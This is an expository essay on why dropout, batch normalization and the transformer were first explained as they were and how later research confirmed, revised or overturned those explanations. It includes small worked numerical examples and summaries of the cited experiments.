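Another account emerged in 2013, and it is exact for linear regression, a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose we apply dropout to the inputs and divide the surviving ones by *p*. An input *x* with weight *w* then adds *wx*/*p* to the prediction with probability *p*, and 0 otherwise. On average it adds *wx*, just as it would without dropout. The variance of this contribution, meaning its average squared distance from *wx*, is

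*p* × (*wx*/*p*)² − (*wx*)² = *w*²*x*² × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Inputs drop out independently, so their variances add up. The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Therefore:

expected loss = ordinary loss + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*w*₁²*x*₁² + *w*₂²*x*₂² + …)

A linear model with weights of 1 and 1 and inputs of 1 and 2 predicts 3. If the correct answer is 3, the loss without dropout is 0. With dropout at *p* = 0.5, the surviving inputs double, so the four equally likely predictions are 0, 2, 4 and 6. Their squared errors are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. The formula gives the same penalty, 1 × (1 + 4) = 5. Training can lower the expected loss to its minimum of 3 by shrinking the second weight to 0.5, but the model then predicts 2. Dropout in linear regression thus amounts to a version of weight decay that penalizes weights more when their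 inputs have large values. Statisticians have used this kind of penalty since 1970 under the name ridge regression.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the analysis to logistic regression, which outputs the probability *q* that the answer is yes. The penalty there is approximate, and each example's share of it is multiplied by *q*(1 − *q*). That factor is 0.25 when *q* is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when *q* is 0.99, so large weights are penalized little if they produce confident predictions. A weight also gets no penalty from examples where its input is zero. Wager and colleagues inferred that dropout should beat ordinary weight decay when the useful inputs are rare, such as a telling word that appears in few documents. They tested this on artificial data with 50 useful inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones. On examples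 with at least one active useful input, dropout reached 73% accuracy and weight decay 66%. They had predicted this result from the theory, but they designed the data to show it.

### One account or several?

For linear regression, averaging and the penalty are two descriptions of the same thing. The four thinned models predict 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the penalty measures how much these predictions vary. The co-adaptation explanation also fits. If two inputs are always equal to 1 and the right answer is 1, weights of 1 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5. With *p* = 0.5, the first pair has a penalty of 1 and the second only 0.5, so dropout favors the second, which does not depend on one particular input.

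The penalty also explains a puzzling experiment. Warde-Farley and colleagues dropped neurons exactly as dropout does, but computed the loss from the combined prediction of all the thinned networks instead of the one in use, and the benefit vanished. In the linear example, the average of 0, 2, 4 and 6 is 3, so the combined prediction has a loss of 0 and there is no penalty. Random noise is therefore not enough, and each thinned network has to be right by itself. But the noise doesn't need to remove neurons. Srivastava and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output by a random number drawn from a bell curve around 1, with the same variance as dropout. This worked as well as dropout or slightly better, with an error of 0.95% against dropout's 1.08% on handwritten digits. The penalty for linear regression depends only on the variance, so we would expect this result from the formula but not from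 the picture of thinned networks.

The accounts conflict in one place. Wager and colleagues point out that in logistic regression, dropout favors rare, useful inputs only when they are co-adapted with other inputs so that together they give a confident prediction. "Preventing co-adaptation" is therefore at best a loose description, even for a model with a single layer. Nobody has derived an exact penalty of this kind for deep networks, so the link between the accounts is a well-supported analogy.

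Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed a more ambitious interpretation in 2016. *Dropping Networks for Transfer Learning* (2018) summarizes it as the view that dropout is approximate Bayesian inference and accounts for the model's uncertainty. A Bayesian model considers many possible settings of its weights, giving more influence to those that explain the data better, and the spread of their predictions shows how uncertain the model is. If dropout approximates this, engineers can leave it on after training, run the same input through the network many times and use the spread of its predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

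Srivastava and colleagues had already noted that dropout, unlike a Bayesian neural network, gives all thinned networks equal weight however well they fit the data. On a small genetics dataset, a Bayesian neural network scored 623 bits, dropout 567 and an ordinary network 440 (higher is better). Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread of predictions does not shrink with more data. In the linear example, the predictions run from 0 to 6 whether the weights came from ten training examples or ten million. Gal and others responded with a method that learns the drop rate from the data. In 2018 Jiri Hron, Alexander Matthews and Ghahramani himself showed that the mathematical objective behind the Bayesian reading was not properly defined. The spread can still be a useful rough signal of uncertainty, but the Bayesian reading is a weak explanation of why dropout improves predictions.

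### An effect nobody had proposed

Dropout usually reduces overfitting but raises the training loss. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, found that it can also lower the training loss, which helps when a network underfits, meaning it does not fit even its training data well. They trained a small image network on ImageNet and got 73.9% accuracy without dropout and 67.9% with dropout throughout training. With dropout only early in training, accuracy was 74.3% and the final training loss was lower than without dropout.

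"Dropout Reduces Underfitting" (2023) found that using dropout only early in training can help a network fit its training data, and traced this to the direction of the training steps. Slopes from a small batch of examples point only roughly in the direction that would reduce the loss on the whole dataset. For about the first thousand steps, dropout made the slopes from different batches closer in direction to one another and to the slopes for the full data. The error in direction fell by 7% to 19% across several networks and training algorithms. The network took smaller steps but moved farther from its starting point, because the steps were more consistent in direction. The earlier explanations of dropout (co-adaptation, averaging and the penalty) all concern overfitting, and none predicted this effect. The gains in accuracy were under one percentage point, but they suggest that dropout has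 at least two effects with separate causes.

### Theory since 2025

The most precise recent account is Mori and Mignacco's *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025). It derives equations for a two-layer network that learns to imitate another network from answers containing random errors. The equations become exact as the number of inputs goes to infinity, and simulations with 50,000 inputs matched them closely. Each hidden neuron learns some of the true pattern and some noise. Neurons that train on the same examples pick up similar noise, which adds up in the output. Dropout makes them train partly on different examples, so much of the noise cancels. It also makes each neuron learn the true pattern less well, but when the answers are noisy, the reduction in noise outweighs this loss. The theory implies that the best drop rate rises with the amount of error in the answers and is close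 to zero when there is none.

Mori and Mignacco's analysis supports both the co-adaptation and the averaging accounts, and makes them measurable. But it assumes that every training step uses a new example, so it leaves out memorization of repeated examples, the problem dropout was meant to solve. They also find that dropout is unnecessary early in training if the learning rate is well chosen.

Dhayalkar (2025), in *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout*, treats training as a random walk among thinned networks and argues that the ones that generalize well form large connected clusters, so the walk passes through many of them. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) studies how dropout can remove so much of a network that no path connects input to output. In a network with ten hidden layers of three neurons each, for example, dropping each neuron with probability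 one half leaves at least one in every layer only about a quarter of the time. The paper proves that this loss of connection can make training break down in deep networks without biases.

This work has not produced one agreed explanation. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists preventing co-adaptation, averaging and sparse activity (few neurons active at once) as reasons dropout works. In 2012, the explanation of dropout's mechanism was plausible but barely tested. By 2026, the mechanism was partly explained, with exact results for simple models and analogies for the large networks people use.

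### Why large language models often train without it

Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout did not help networks trained on only 100 or 500 handwritten digits. Its benefit grew with more data and then declined. They suggested that dropout helps most when there is enough data that a network cannot memorize it despite the noise dropout adds, but not so much that overfitting stops being a problem.

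Large language models are usually well past that point. *No Train No Gain* (2023) reports that even the largest typically go through their training text no more than once, because new text is more useful than repeated text. A model that sees each passage once has little opportunity to memorize it. Dropout still makes the slopes noisier, and Srivastava and colleagues reported that it made training two to three times slower. Drop rates fell from 50% in 2012 to 10% in language models such as BERT and GPT-2, and the developers of LLaMA, released in 2023, reported no dropout. In image networks, batch normalization, which the next section covers, had taken over part of dropout's role.

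Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether omitting dropout was right. They trained language models of up to 1.4 billion weights, with and without dropout, on text seen once. The models without dropout were better at predicting held-out text, telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and, after further training, answering questions. Using dropout only early in training also hurt performance, so the 2023 finding on images did not carry over to these models.

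Liu, Bauer and Manning also tried to change facts stored in the models. One editing method succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, while another showed no difference. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so that changing one is not enough. Srivastava and colleagues had doubted that networks would copy neurons in this way, since copies are an inefficient defense against noise. Neither group counted copies directly, so it is still unclear whether dropout produces them.

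Dropout may become useful to language models again. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that developers now often repeat high-quality text because new text is running short, and that too much repetition makes models overfit. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) includes dropout among the remedies it tests for repeated data, and *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists carefully tuned dropout among the remedies already proposed. The original account therefore partly succeeds at prediction, because it indicates roughly when dropout should help. It doesn't give the best drop rate for a real network, and Mori and Mignacco note that people still often choose the rate by rule of thumb.

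## Why was the first explanation of batch normalization abandoned?

Batch normalization rescales the numbers inside a network at every training step. It lets networks train several times faster, and by 2018 most deep learning models used it by default. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) argued that it works by keeping the inputs to each layer steady. Researchers largely gave up this explanation after a 2018 experiment made the inputs unsteady again and found that networks with batch normalization trained just as well.

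### Normalizing a batch

Batch normalization works on a neuron's total input, before the neuron applies its nonlinear function. Suppose a batch has four training examples, and they give one neuron totals of 3, 9, 11 and 17. The mean is 10 and the variance is (49 + 1 + 1 + 49)/4 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. The network then multiplies by a number γ and adds a number β, both of which it learns along with its weights:

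new total = γ × (total − batch mean) / batch standard deviation + β

With γ = 2 and β = 1, the four totals become −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. With γ = 5 and β = 10, they return to their original values, so the network can undo the normalization if that reduces the loss. After training, fixed averages replace the batch's mean and standard deviation, so the prediction for one image does not depend on which other images are in its batch.

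Now suppose training changes the earlier layers so that every total doubles and then rises by 4. The totals become 10, 22, 26 and 38, with a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 10. Normalization again gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, so the change has no effect on later layers.

The backward pass has to take the normalization into account. Otherwise, Ioffe and Szegedy explain, gradient descent raises a neuron's bias to reduce the loss, normalization subtracts the increase, and the loss stays the same. The next step raises the bias again, and it grows without limit. Some of their early versions failed because they left the normalization out of the backward pass.

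### The explanation of 2015

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a network trained to read crisp handwritten digits and then given fuzzy gray ones. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the new images helps. Ioffe and Szegedy applied the same idea to the layers inside a network. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, whose weights are also changing, so it must keep adapting to new inputs. They called this internal covariate shift and argued that normalization speeds up training by reducing it.

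To test their explanation, Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network on handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical neuron in its last hidden layer. The inputs drifted a great deal without normalization and much less with it, and the normalized network learned faster. But normalization could have caused the steadier inputs and the faster learning separately, and the experiment could not rule this out.

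Their main result came from a large ImageNet network:

| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization added | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Batch normalization, other changes, learning rate 5 times higher | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Batch normalization, other changes, learning rate 30 times higher | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

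The paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row. Normalization alone cut the steps by a factor of about 2.3. The other changes included removing dropout, weakening weight decay and shuffling the examples more thoroughly, and most were not tested separately. However, normalization made some of these changes possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the original network's learning rate fivefold without normalization, its weights grew too large for the computer to represent.

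Ioffe and Szegedy also listed effects that had little to do with steady inputs. If all the weights into a neuron double, its totals double too, and normalization cancels the change. The slopes for those weights are halved, so weights that have grown large receive smaller updates, which makes a high learning rate less dangerous. Normalization also adds randomness, because the value for one image depends on the others in its batch, and this somewhat reduces overfitting, as dropout does. They wrote that the effect of normalization on the slopes in the backward pass "remains an area of further study".

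Readers of the 2015 batch normalization paper mostly remembered the explanation in its title, *Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift*. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited the paper with identifying an important problem and offered another way to solve it. Lipton and Steinhardt criticized the covariate shift explanation as untested speculation, and Ali Rahimi used it as an example in a 2017 speech that compared machine learning to alchemy.

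### Bringing the shift back

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization. The normalized network learned faster and reached 83% accuracy on new images, against 80% without normalization, but its layers' inputs were hardly any steadier during training.

"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" (2018) tested the first explanation by deliberately making the inputs to the layers less steady. It added random noise with a nonzero mean after each normalization layer and changed the distribution of the noise at every training step. The inputs became less steady than in a network without normalization, but the noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized network without noise, and much better than the network without normalization. Adding the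 same noise to the network without normalization stopped it from training at all. If normalization worked by steadying the inputs, the noise should have removed most of the benefit.

Because the mean and spread of the inputs might be a poor measure of the shift that matters, Santurkar and colleagues also tried a measure closer to the original argument, that changes in earlier layers disrupt learning in later ones. They computed the slopes of the loss with respect to a layer's weights before and after the earlier layers were updated. The more the two sets of slopes differ, the more the layer has to readjust. The slopes differed as much with normalization as without it, and often more. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions, the slopes hardly changed without normalization, but with it the slopes before and after were almost unrelated. The normalized network still reached a much lower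 loss.

### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. Gradient descent works best when the slope stays nearly the same along each step. If the slope changes abruptly, a long step can raise the loss. The researchers moved different distances along the direction of a training step and measured how much the slopes changed. Early in training, the slopes changed nearly 100 times less in the normalized network, so it could safely be trained with longer steps.

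"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" also tested dividing the totals by other measures of their size, such as the average or largest absolute value. These methods smoothed the loss and sped up training about as much as batch normalization did, although they made the layers' inputs shift more than in a network without normalization. This result is hard to explain if batch normalization helps by keeping those inputs steady, but it fits the explanation that it helps by smoothing the loss.

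Santurkar and colleagues supported their account with theorems. One compares two identical networks, one of which has a normalization layer added after one of its layers. The slopes here are those of the loss with respect to one neuron's totals in a batch, and σ is the standard deviation of those totals:

(size of slopes with normalization)² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × ((size of slopes without it)² − two terms that are never negative)

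If γ is no larger than σ, the normalized network's slopes cannot be larger than the unnormalized network's. Santurkar and colleagues reported that σ tends to be large in practice. But the theorem covers only one added layer at one moment in training, and it treats γ and β as constant even though the network learns them. For the slopes with respect to the weights, which gradient descent uses, the corresponding result covers only the worst case over possible inputs.

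In *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) objected that this kind of smoothing could speed up gradient descent by at most a constant factor. They also pointed out that the analysis considers only the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. The loss can be well behaved in that direction and still have long, nearly flat valleys elsewhere, where training is slow.

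Kohler and colleagues' own account separates the length of a neuron's weights from their direction. Weights of 3 and 4 point in the same direction as weights of 6 and 8, and normalization makes the two pairs equivalent. The original weights determine only the direction, and the network learns the length separately through γ. Kohler and colleagues proved that this helps a single neuron that sorts examples into two classes, if the data follow a bell curve. All the points where the slope is zero then lie on one line through the origin, so once the network finds the direction, it only has to find the right distance along that line. The remaining error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at each step, a faster rate than is known for ordinary gradient descent on this problem. The proof needs a special rule for choosing the step size, and real data rarely follow a bell curve, but their experiments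 on real data were encouraging.

### Learning rates and depth

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, found that most of the benefit comes from higher learning rates. With normalization, their 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 in 165 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes. When they trained the normalized network at 0.0001 too, it was no more accurate than the unnormalized one.

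The unnormalized network failed at high learning rates because its activations (the outputs of its neurons) exploded. After one bad step, the activations in layer 80 were orders of magnitude larger than those in layer 8, and the loss diverged. Normalization prevents this by resetting the scale at every layer. Bjorck and colleagues also tried normalizing only the output of the last block of layers. This gave about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy, although it did nothing to steady the inputs of the earlier layers.

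Their network was a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Santurkar and colleagues had left residual networks out of their experiments because these seemed to offer some of the same benefits as normalization, which would have confused the comparison. But the two methods were usually used together, and the combination let researchers train networks with a thousand layers.

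*Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) explained why normalization makes deep residual networks easier to train. Each residual block adds its output to its input. At the start of training, an unnormalized block's output has about the same variance as its input, so the variance doubles at each block and grows by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ over 100 blocks. With normalization, each block's output has a variance of about 1, whatever the size of its input. After 100 blocks the total variance is only about 100, and the hundredth block contributes about 1% of it. Most blocks therefore change their input very little at first, and the deep network behaves like a much shallower one, which is easy to train.

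If this was right, making each block's output small at the start should give the same benefit without normalization. De and Smith multiplied each block's output by a single learned number that began at 0. On CIFAR-10, a 1,000-layer network reached 94.3% accuracy this way, compared with 94.6% with batch normalization. When the number began at 1, networks of 100 or more layers did not train.

They also kept the activations from exploding another way, by dividing the sum of each block's input and output by √2. A 100-layer network then reached only 88.9% accuracy, and a 1,000-layer one did not train. Preventing explosions was therefore not enough, and each block's output also had to start out small compared with its input.

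De and Smith also disputed the emphasis on learning rates. They found that with small batches, networks with and without normalization did best at similar learning rates, far below the highest they could tolerate, and the normalized networks were still more accurate. Higher learning rates helped only with large batches. The disagreement may be partly due to depth. De and Smith made this comparison with a 16-layer network, while Bjorck and colleagues used 110 layers, and a deep network without normalization may fail to train even at moderate learning rates.

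### Doing without it

If researchers know what batch normalization does, they should be able to remove it and supply the same benefits in other ways. Brock, De and colleagues did this for residual networks in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021). They also had practical reasons to remove it, since batch normalization takes a lot of computation, works badly with small batches, and lets examples influence one another, which often causes programming errors.

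| What batch normalization does | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Makes each block's output small at the start of training | Fixed multipliers before and after each block |
| Stops the positive outputs of ReLU neurons from pushing later totals away from zero | Rescaling each neuron's incoming weights so that they average zero |
| Adds noise that reduces overfitting | Dropout and a related method |
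| Makes training stable with large batches and high learning rates | A cap on each update relative to the size of the weights |

With all four replacements, networks with 50 and 200 layers matched or beat their normalized counterparts on ImageNet over a wide range of batch sizes. Without the last replacement, they fell behind at large batch sizes. A new design without normalization then reached 86.5% accuracy, the best at the time for a network trained without extra data. That record is weaker evidence about batch normalization, because Brock and colleagues also changed other parts of the design. In *Normalizer-Free Networks* (2021), a talk about this work, De called the small initial outputs the most important of the four benefits.

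Language models mostly use layer normalization, which computes the mean and standard deviation over the neurons for a single example, so examples do not affect one another. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced it with tanh(α*x*), a simple S-shaped function with a learned α. They chose this function after noticing that layer normalization often had an S-shaped effect on its inputs. Their networks matched or exceeded the normalized ones on images and text, mostly without further tuning. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) studies removing normalization during training and treats the last normalization layer separately because it sets the scale of the output. Bjorck and colleagues' finding about normalizing only the end of a network suggests that this separate treatment is sensible.

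### Grosse's defense of the original paper

Grosse (2021) argues in a University of Toronto course lecture, *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay*, that people knew much more about batch normalization in 2015 than Rahimi's speech suggested. Grosse compares asking why it helps to asking an organic chemist what nitrogen does. The chemist can explain its role in a particular molecule, but no short answer covers every molecule. Batch normalization has several effects, and which ones matter depends on the task, the network and the training algorithm. Ioffe and Szegedy had listed most of these effects, and Grosse judges their analysis "very close to the modern understanding".

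Grosse also defends part of the idea behind internal covariate shift. Suppose a neuron has one weight and a bias, and its input is 9 for half the examples and 11 for the other half. If we train it with squared error, the loss curves about 10,000 times more sharply in one direction than in another, a problem called poor conditioning. A learning rate low enough for the sharp direction takes thousands of steps to halve the error in the flat one. If we subtract the mean, the inputs become −1 and 1, the loss curves equally in all directions, and gradient descent with the right learning rate reaches the minimum in one step. Yann LeCun and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that poor conditioning affects the hidden layers of neural networks, whose inputs drift away from zero during training.

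In this example, learning is slow without centering even though the inputs do not change during training. The poor conditioning caused by inputs far from zero is therefore a different problem from inputs that change. Ioffe and Szegedy mentioned both problems and cited earlier findings that networks train faster on centered inputs, but they presented keeping inputs steady as the main benefit of batch normalization.

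Grosse accepts that the noise experiment counts against the simplest version of the story, in which batch normalization helps by centering the inputs to the next layer. The usual practice of normalizing before the ReLU also counts against it, because a ReLU never gives a negative output, so the next layer's inputs are not centered anyway. But the next layer has its own normalization step. Suppose the noise adds 3 to a neuron's output for every example in the batch, and the weight from that neuron to one in the next layer is 2. The second neuron's total then rises by 6 for every example, and subtracting the batch mean removes the 6. The noise therefore does not bring back poor conditioning, and the experiment does not show that conditioning is unimportant.

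This reply is only partly convincing. It covers noise that shifts all the examples in a batch equally, but the noise Santurkar and colleagues added also varied from example to example. That variation does not cancel, and neither does rescaling the outputs of different neurons by different amounts. Grosse credited the idea to a conversation with Ioffe and Ian Goodfellow, knew of no published paper on it and suggested that students test it. The conditioning account has better support. In 2019 Ghorbani and colleagues found that the loss of a neural network curves very sharply in a few directions, and that these directions disappear with batch normalization. In 2020 Vardan Papyan traced such directions to outputs that are not centered.

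Grosse also describes an important effect that the original paper missed. Because normalization cancels the length of a neuron's weights, the slope is always at a right angle to the weights. A step in that direction makes the weights longer, just as a straight step along the edge of a circular pond takes a walker slightly farther from its center. When the weights have doubled in length, their slopes have halved, and each step changes their direction only a quarter as much. The effective learning rate therefore falls during training, even if nobody lowers it. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) identifies another side effect. Activation functions with mostly positive outputs make weights drift toward negative values, and normalization that centers its inputs suppresses this drift. RMSNorm, a newer method that many recent networks use, rescales without centering and so does not suppress it.

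Grosse is right that Rahimi exaggerated when he said people knew "almost nothing". But Ioffe and Szegedy named one effect in their title, and Grosse concedes that their paper did not try to find out which effects mattered. Other researchers investigated that between 2018 and 2021.

### What people say about it now

The International Conference on Machine Learning gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time Award in July 2025. The recording page, SlidesLive's *Batch Normalization* (2025), gives the subtitle of Ioffe's talk as "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". According to a viewer's notes, *BatchNorm ten years on*, Ioffe recalled that the technique cut training from thirty days to fifteen, and that higher learning rates then cut it to three. The notes add that Ioffe discussed later research for and against the proposed explanations. An AI-written review in Conference Intel's *Batch Normalization*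 (2025) reports that Ioffe acknowledged what the paper got wrong about covariate shift and included the smoothing account. The review is a weak source, but its report fits the talk's subtitle.

The original explanation has lasted longer in teaching than in research. *Deep Learning for Physicists* still presents normalization as the solution to internal covariate shift, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes later layers as chasing a moving target. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers the smoothing account because it is easier to test, but calls the two views complementary. They could be complementary if internal covariate shift means poor conditioning, as Grosse uses the term, but they are hard to combine if it means unsteady inputs, because the noise experiment made the inputs much less steady with almost no harm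 to training.

### The four tests

| Test | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Pass for faster training, though nobody had forecast how much faster | Same |
| Attribution | Partial pass: adding normalization alone cut the steps by more than half, but nobody had separated its effects | Pass for residual networks, where researchers replaced the effects one by one |
| Mechanism | Fail: no experiment could have distinguished steady inputs from other explanations | Partial pass: several effects are well supported, but their importance varies between networks |
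| Prediction | Partial pass: the paper's reasoning implied that high learning rates would work, and they did | Pass for residual networks, partial pass elsewhere |

The judgment about whether the 2015 explanation made successful predictions is the least certain. Ioffe and Szegedy showed mathematically that normalization makes large weights less likely to destabilize training, and their experiments confirmed that it allows much higher learning rates. But this follows from the way normalization cancels the scale of the weights, and it would be true even if internal covariate shift did no harm. They also trained an ImageNet network with S-shaped functions to 69.8% accuracy, while the same kind of network without normalization did no better than chance. They presented this as evidence that reducing the shift helps, but normalization also keeps the inputs to the S-shaped function out of its flat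 parts, which could explain the result equally well.

By contrast, De and Smith derived a specific requirement from their theory, that each block's multiplier start at about 1/√*d* or less, where *d* is the number of blocks. Networks of up to 1,000 layers that met this requirement trained without normalization. For a new network design, researchers still have to find out by experiment which effects of normalization it needs.

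## Did the transformer's inventors know what they had built?

The transformer is the network design behind today's large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a faster and more accurate way to translate text. The eight researchers, who did the work at Google, could explain why it would train quickly, and they hoped to use it on images and sound too. They did not test whether its lead over older designs grows with the amount of computation, a property that later work suggests is its most valuable.

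### How attention works

Before 2017, many of the best translation systems processed text in order, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that updates a running summary at each token, so information about the first word of a long sentence has to survive dozens of updates. Attention carries information directly from one token to another. Earlier systems had added attention to recurrent networks, and the transformer kept attention but removed the recurrent part.

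Take the sentence "Ana gave the dog water because it was thirsty". Attention updates the numbers for "it" in five steps:

1. The network multiplies each token's numbers by three sets of learned weights, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. Each of these is a list of numbers.
2. The network compares the query for "it" with the key of every token by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, an operation called the dot product. If the query is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the key for "dog" is (2, 1, 3, 1), the dot product is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 6. Suppose "water" gives 2 and "Ana" gives 0, and ignore the other words.
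3. The network divides each dot product by the square root of the number of entries in a key. Here that is √4 = 2, so the scores become 3, 1 and 0.
4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to one. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and divides each by their total. The attention weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.
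5. The network adds up the values of the three words in those proportions, so the new numbers for "it" come mostly from "dog".

For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked in tables Q, K and V and *d* entries in each key, this is:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √*d*) V

The link between "it" and "dog" comes entirely from weights that the network learned in training.

The 2017 transformer ran eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own learned weights and 64-entry keys. The output then went through a feed-forward layer, a small network with 2,048 ReLU neurons that processed each token separately. Although the paper was titled "Attention Is All You Need", the feed-forward layers held about two-thirds of the weights in the half of the network that read the source sentence. The design also used residual connections and layer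 normalization. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine waves to the input to mark each token's position.

### The reasons given in 2017

The transformer's inventors dropped recurrence mainly for speed. An LSTM cannot process the fiftieth token until it has finished the forty-ninth, while a transformer in training processes all fifty at once. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors, later explained in The Batch's interview *AI Transformed* that modern chips do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly, so a chip that multiplies one list of numbers by a table of weights spends 99% of its time reading the table from memory. Processing a whole sequence together lets the chip use each read of the table for many tokens.

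Another reason was the distance information has to travel. A recurrent network takes 49 updates to carry information from the first token to the fiftieth, while attention takes one. Hochreiter's work on vanishing gradients had implied that long paths make learning hard, and Vaswani and colleagues cited later work by Hochreiter and others on this problem. They also calculated that, for *n* tokens with *d* numbers each, an attention layer needs on the order of *n*² × *d* operations and a recurrent layer *n* × *d*². With 50 tokens and 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth as many operations. With 5,000 tokens, it needs about ten times as many, so this advantage applied to sentences and not to long documents.

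These reasons were sound, and anyone could check them by counting. They implied that a transformer would train faster and might learn distant relationships more easily, but not that it would translate better.

Vaswani and colleagues also gave a reason for dividing by the square root of the key size. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the product of each pair of entries also has variance 1. With 64 entries, the dot product is the sum of 64 such products, so its variance is 64 and its standard deviation is 8. Suppose two tokens' dot products differ by 8. Softmax then gives them weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Small changes in the dot products hardly alter these weights, so the slopes are close to zero and learning stalls. Dividing by 8 reduces the difference to 1, and the weights become 0.73 and 0.27. A small change in a dot product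 now moves the weights about 70 times as much.

The calculation is correct under its assumptions, which hold at best near the start of training. Other researchers had already found that dot products without the division did worse than a rival method when keys were large. But "Attention Is All You Need" introduces the explanation with "We suspect", and its ablations do not include a transformer without the division.

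### What the experiments established

Translation researchers use a score called BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. From English to German, the larger transformer scored 28.4, against 26.4 for the best earlier system, which combined several networks. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on eight graphics processors, using about a third as much computation as the rival that needed the least. From English to French, "Attention Is All You Need" gives the larger model's score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. The best earlier combination of networks scored 41.3.

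The researchers then varied the smaller model, measuring each version on a separate set of German translations:

| Change to the model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| 1 head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 32 heads instead of 8 | 25.4 |
| Keys with 16 entries instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| 2 layers instead of 6 | 23.7 |
| 8 layers instead of 6 | 25.5 |
| 4,096 feed-forward neurons instead of 2,048 | 26.2 |
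| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Learned position markers instead of sine waves | 25.7 |

Vaswani and colleagues had argued that a single head averages over too many things at once. The drop to 24.9 with one head fits this, but their argument did not imply that eight heads would be about right. They chose sine waves to mark word positions partly because these might help with sentences longer than any in training. They did not test this, and learned markers did about as well. When smaller keys made the results worse, they inferred that comparing a query with a key "is not easy" and that something more sophisticated than a dot product might work better.

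None of these experiments removed attention, the feed-forward layers, the residual connections or the normalization. The scores for rival systems came from other groups' papers, and those systems differed from the transformer in many ways besides recurrence. The 2017 evidence therefore showed that the complete model worked and which settings suited it, but only partly showed which components were responsible for its performance.

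### What the inventors expected

In the paper's conclusion, the transformer's inventors said they planned to apply it to images, audio and video. They had also tried it on one task besides translation, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. They wrote that it did "surprisingly well", and it nearly matched the best specialized system after training on only 40,000 sentences. They expected bigger models to be better and confirmed this within a narrow range, up to 213 million weights.

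Their later recollections mostly agree with this. At a 2024 event that NVIDIA hosted and wrote up, Aidan Gomez said the aim of handling every kind of data was there "on day zero". Llion Jones recalled that they had begun removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and were surprised when it improved. Ashish Vaswani told the University of Southern California that he had wanted a single model for all kinds of data, "just like the human brain" (Dawson 2023, *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT*). Dawson adds that something like ChatGPT was not necessarily the goal. Shazeer told The Batch he was "very pleasantly surprised" that people could train one transformer at great expense and then adapt it cheaply to many problems.

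The plans in "Attention Is All You Need" support the claim that Vaswani and colleagues hoped the transformer would be general, although people may remember an ambition as clearer than it was once it has succeeded. The paper contains no forecast of large language models. Vaswani and colleagues expected faster training and better translation, and partly expected uses beyond language, but they did not expect what happened when others made transformers thousands of times larger.

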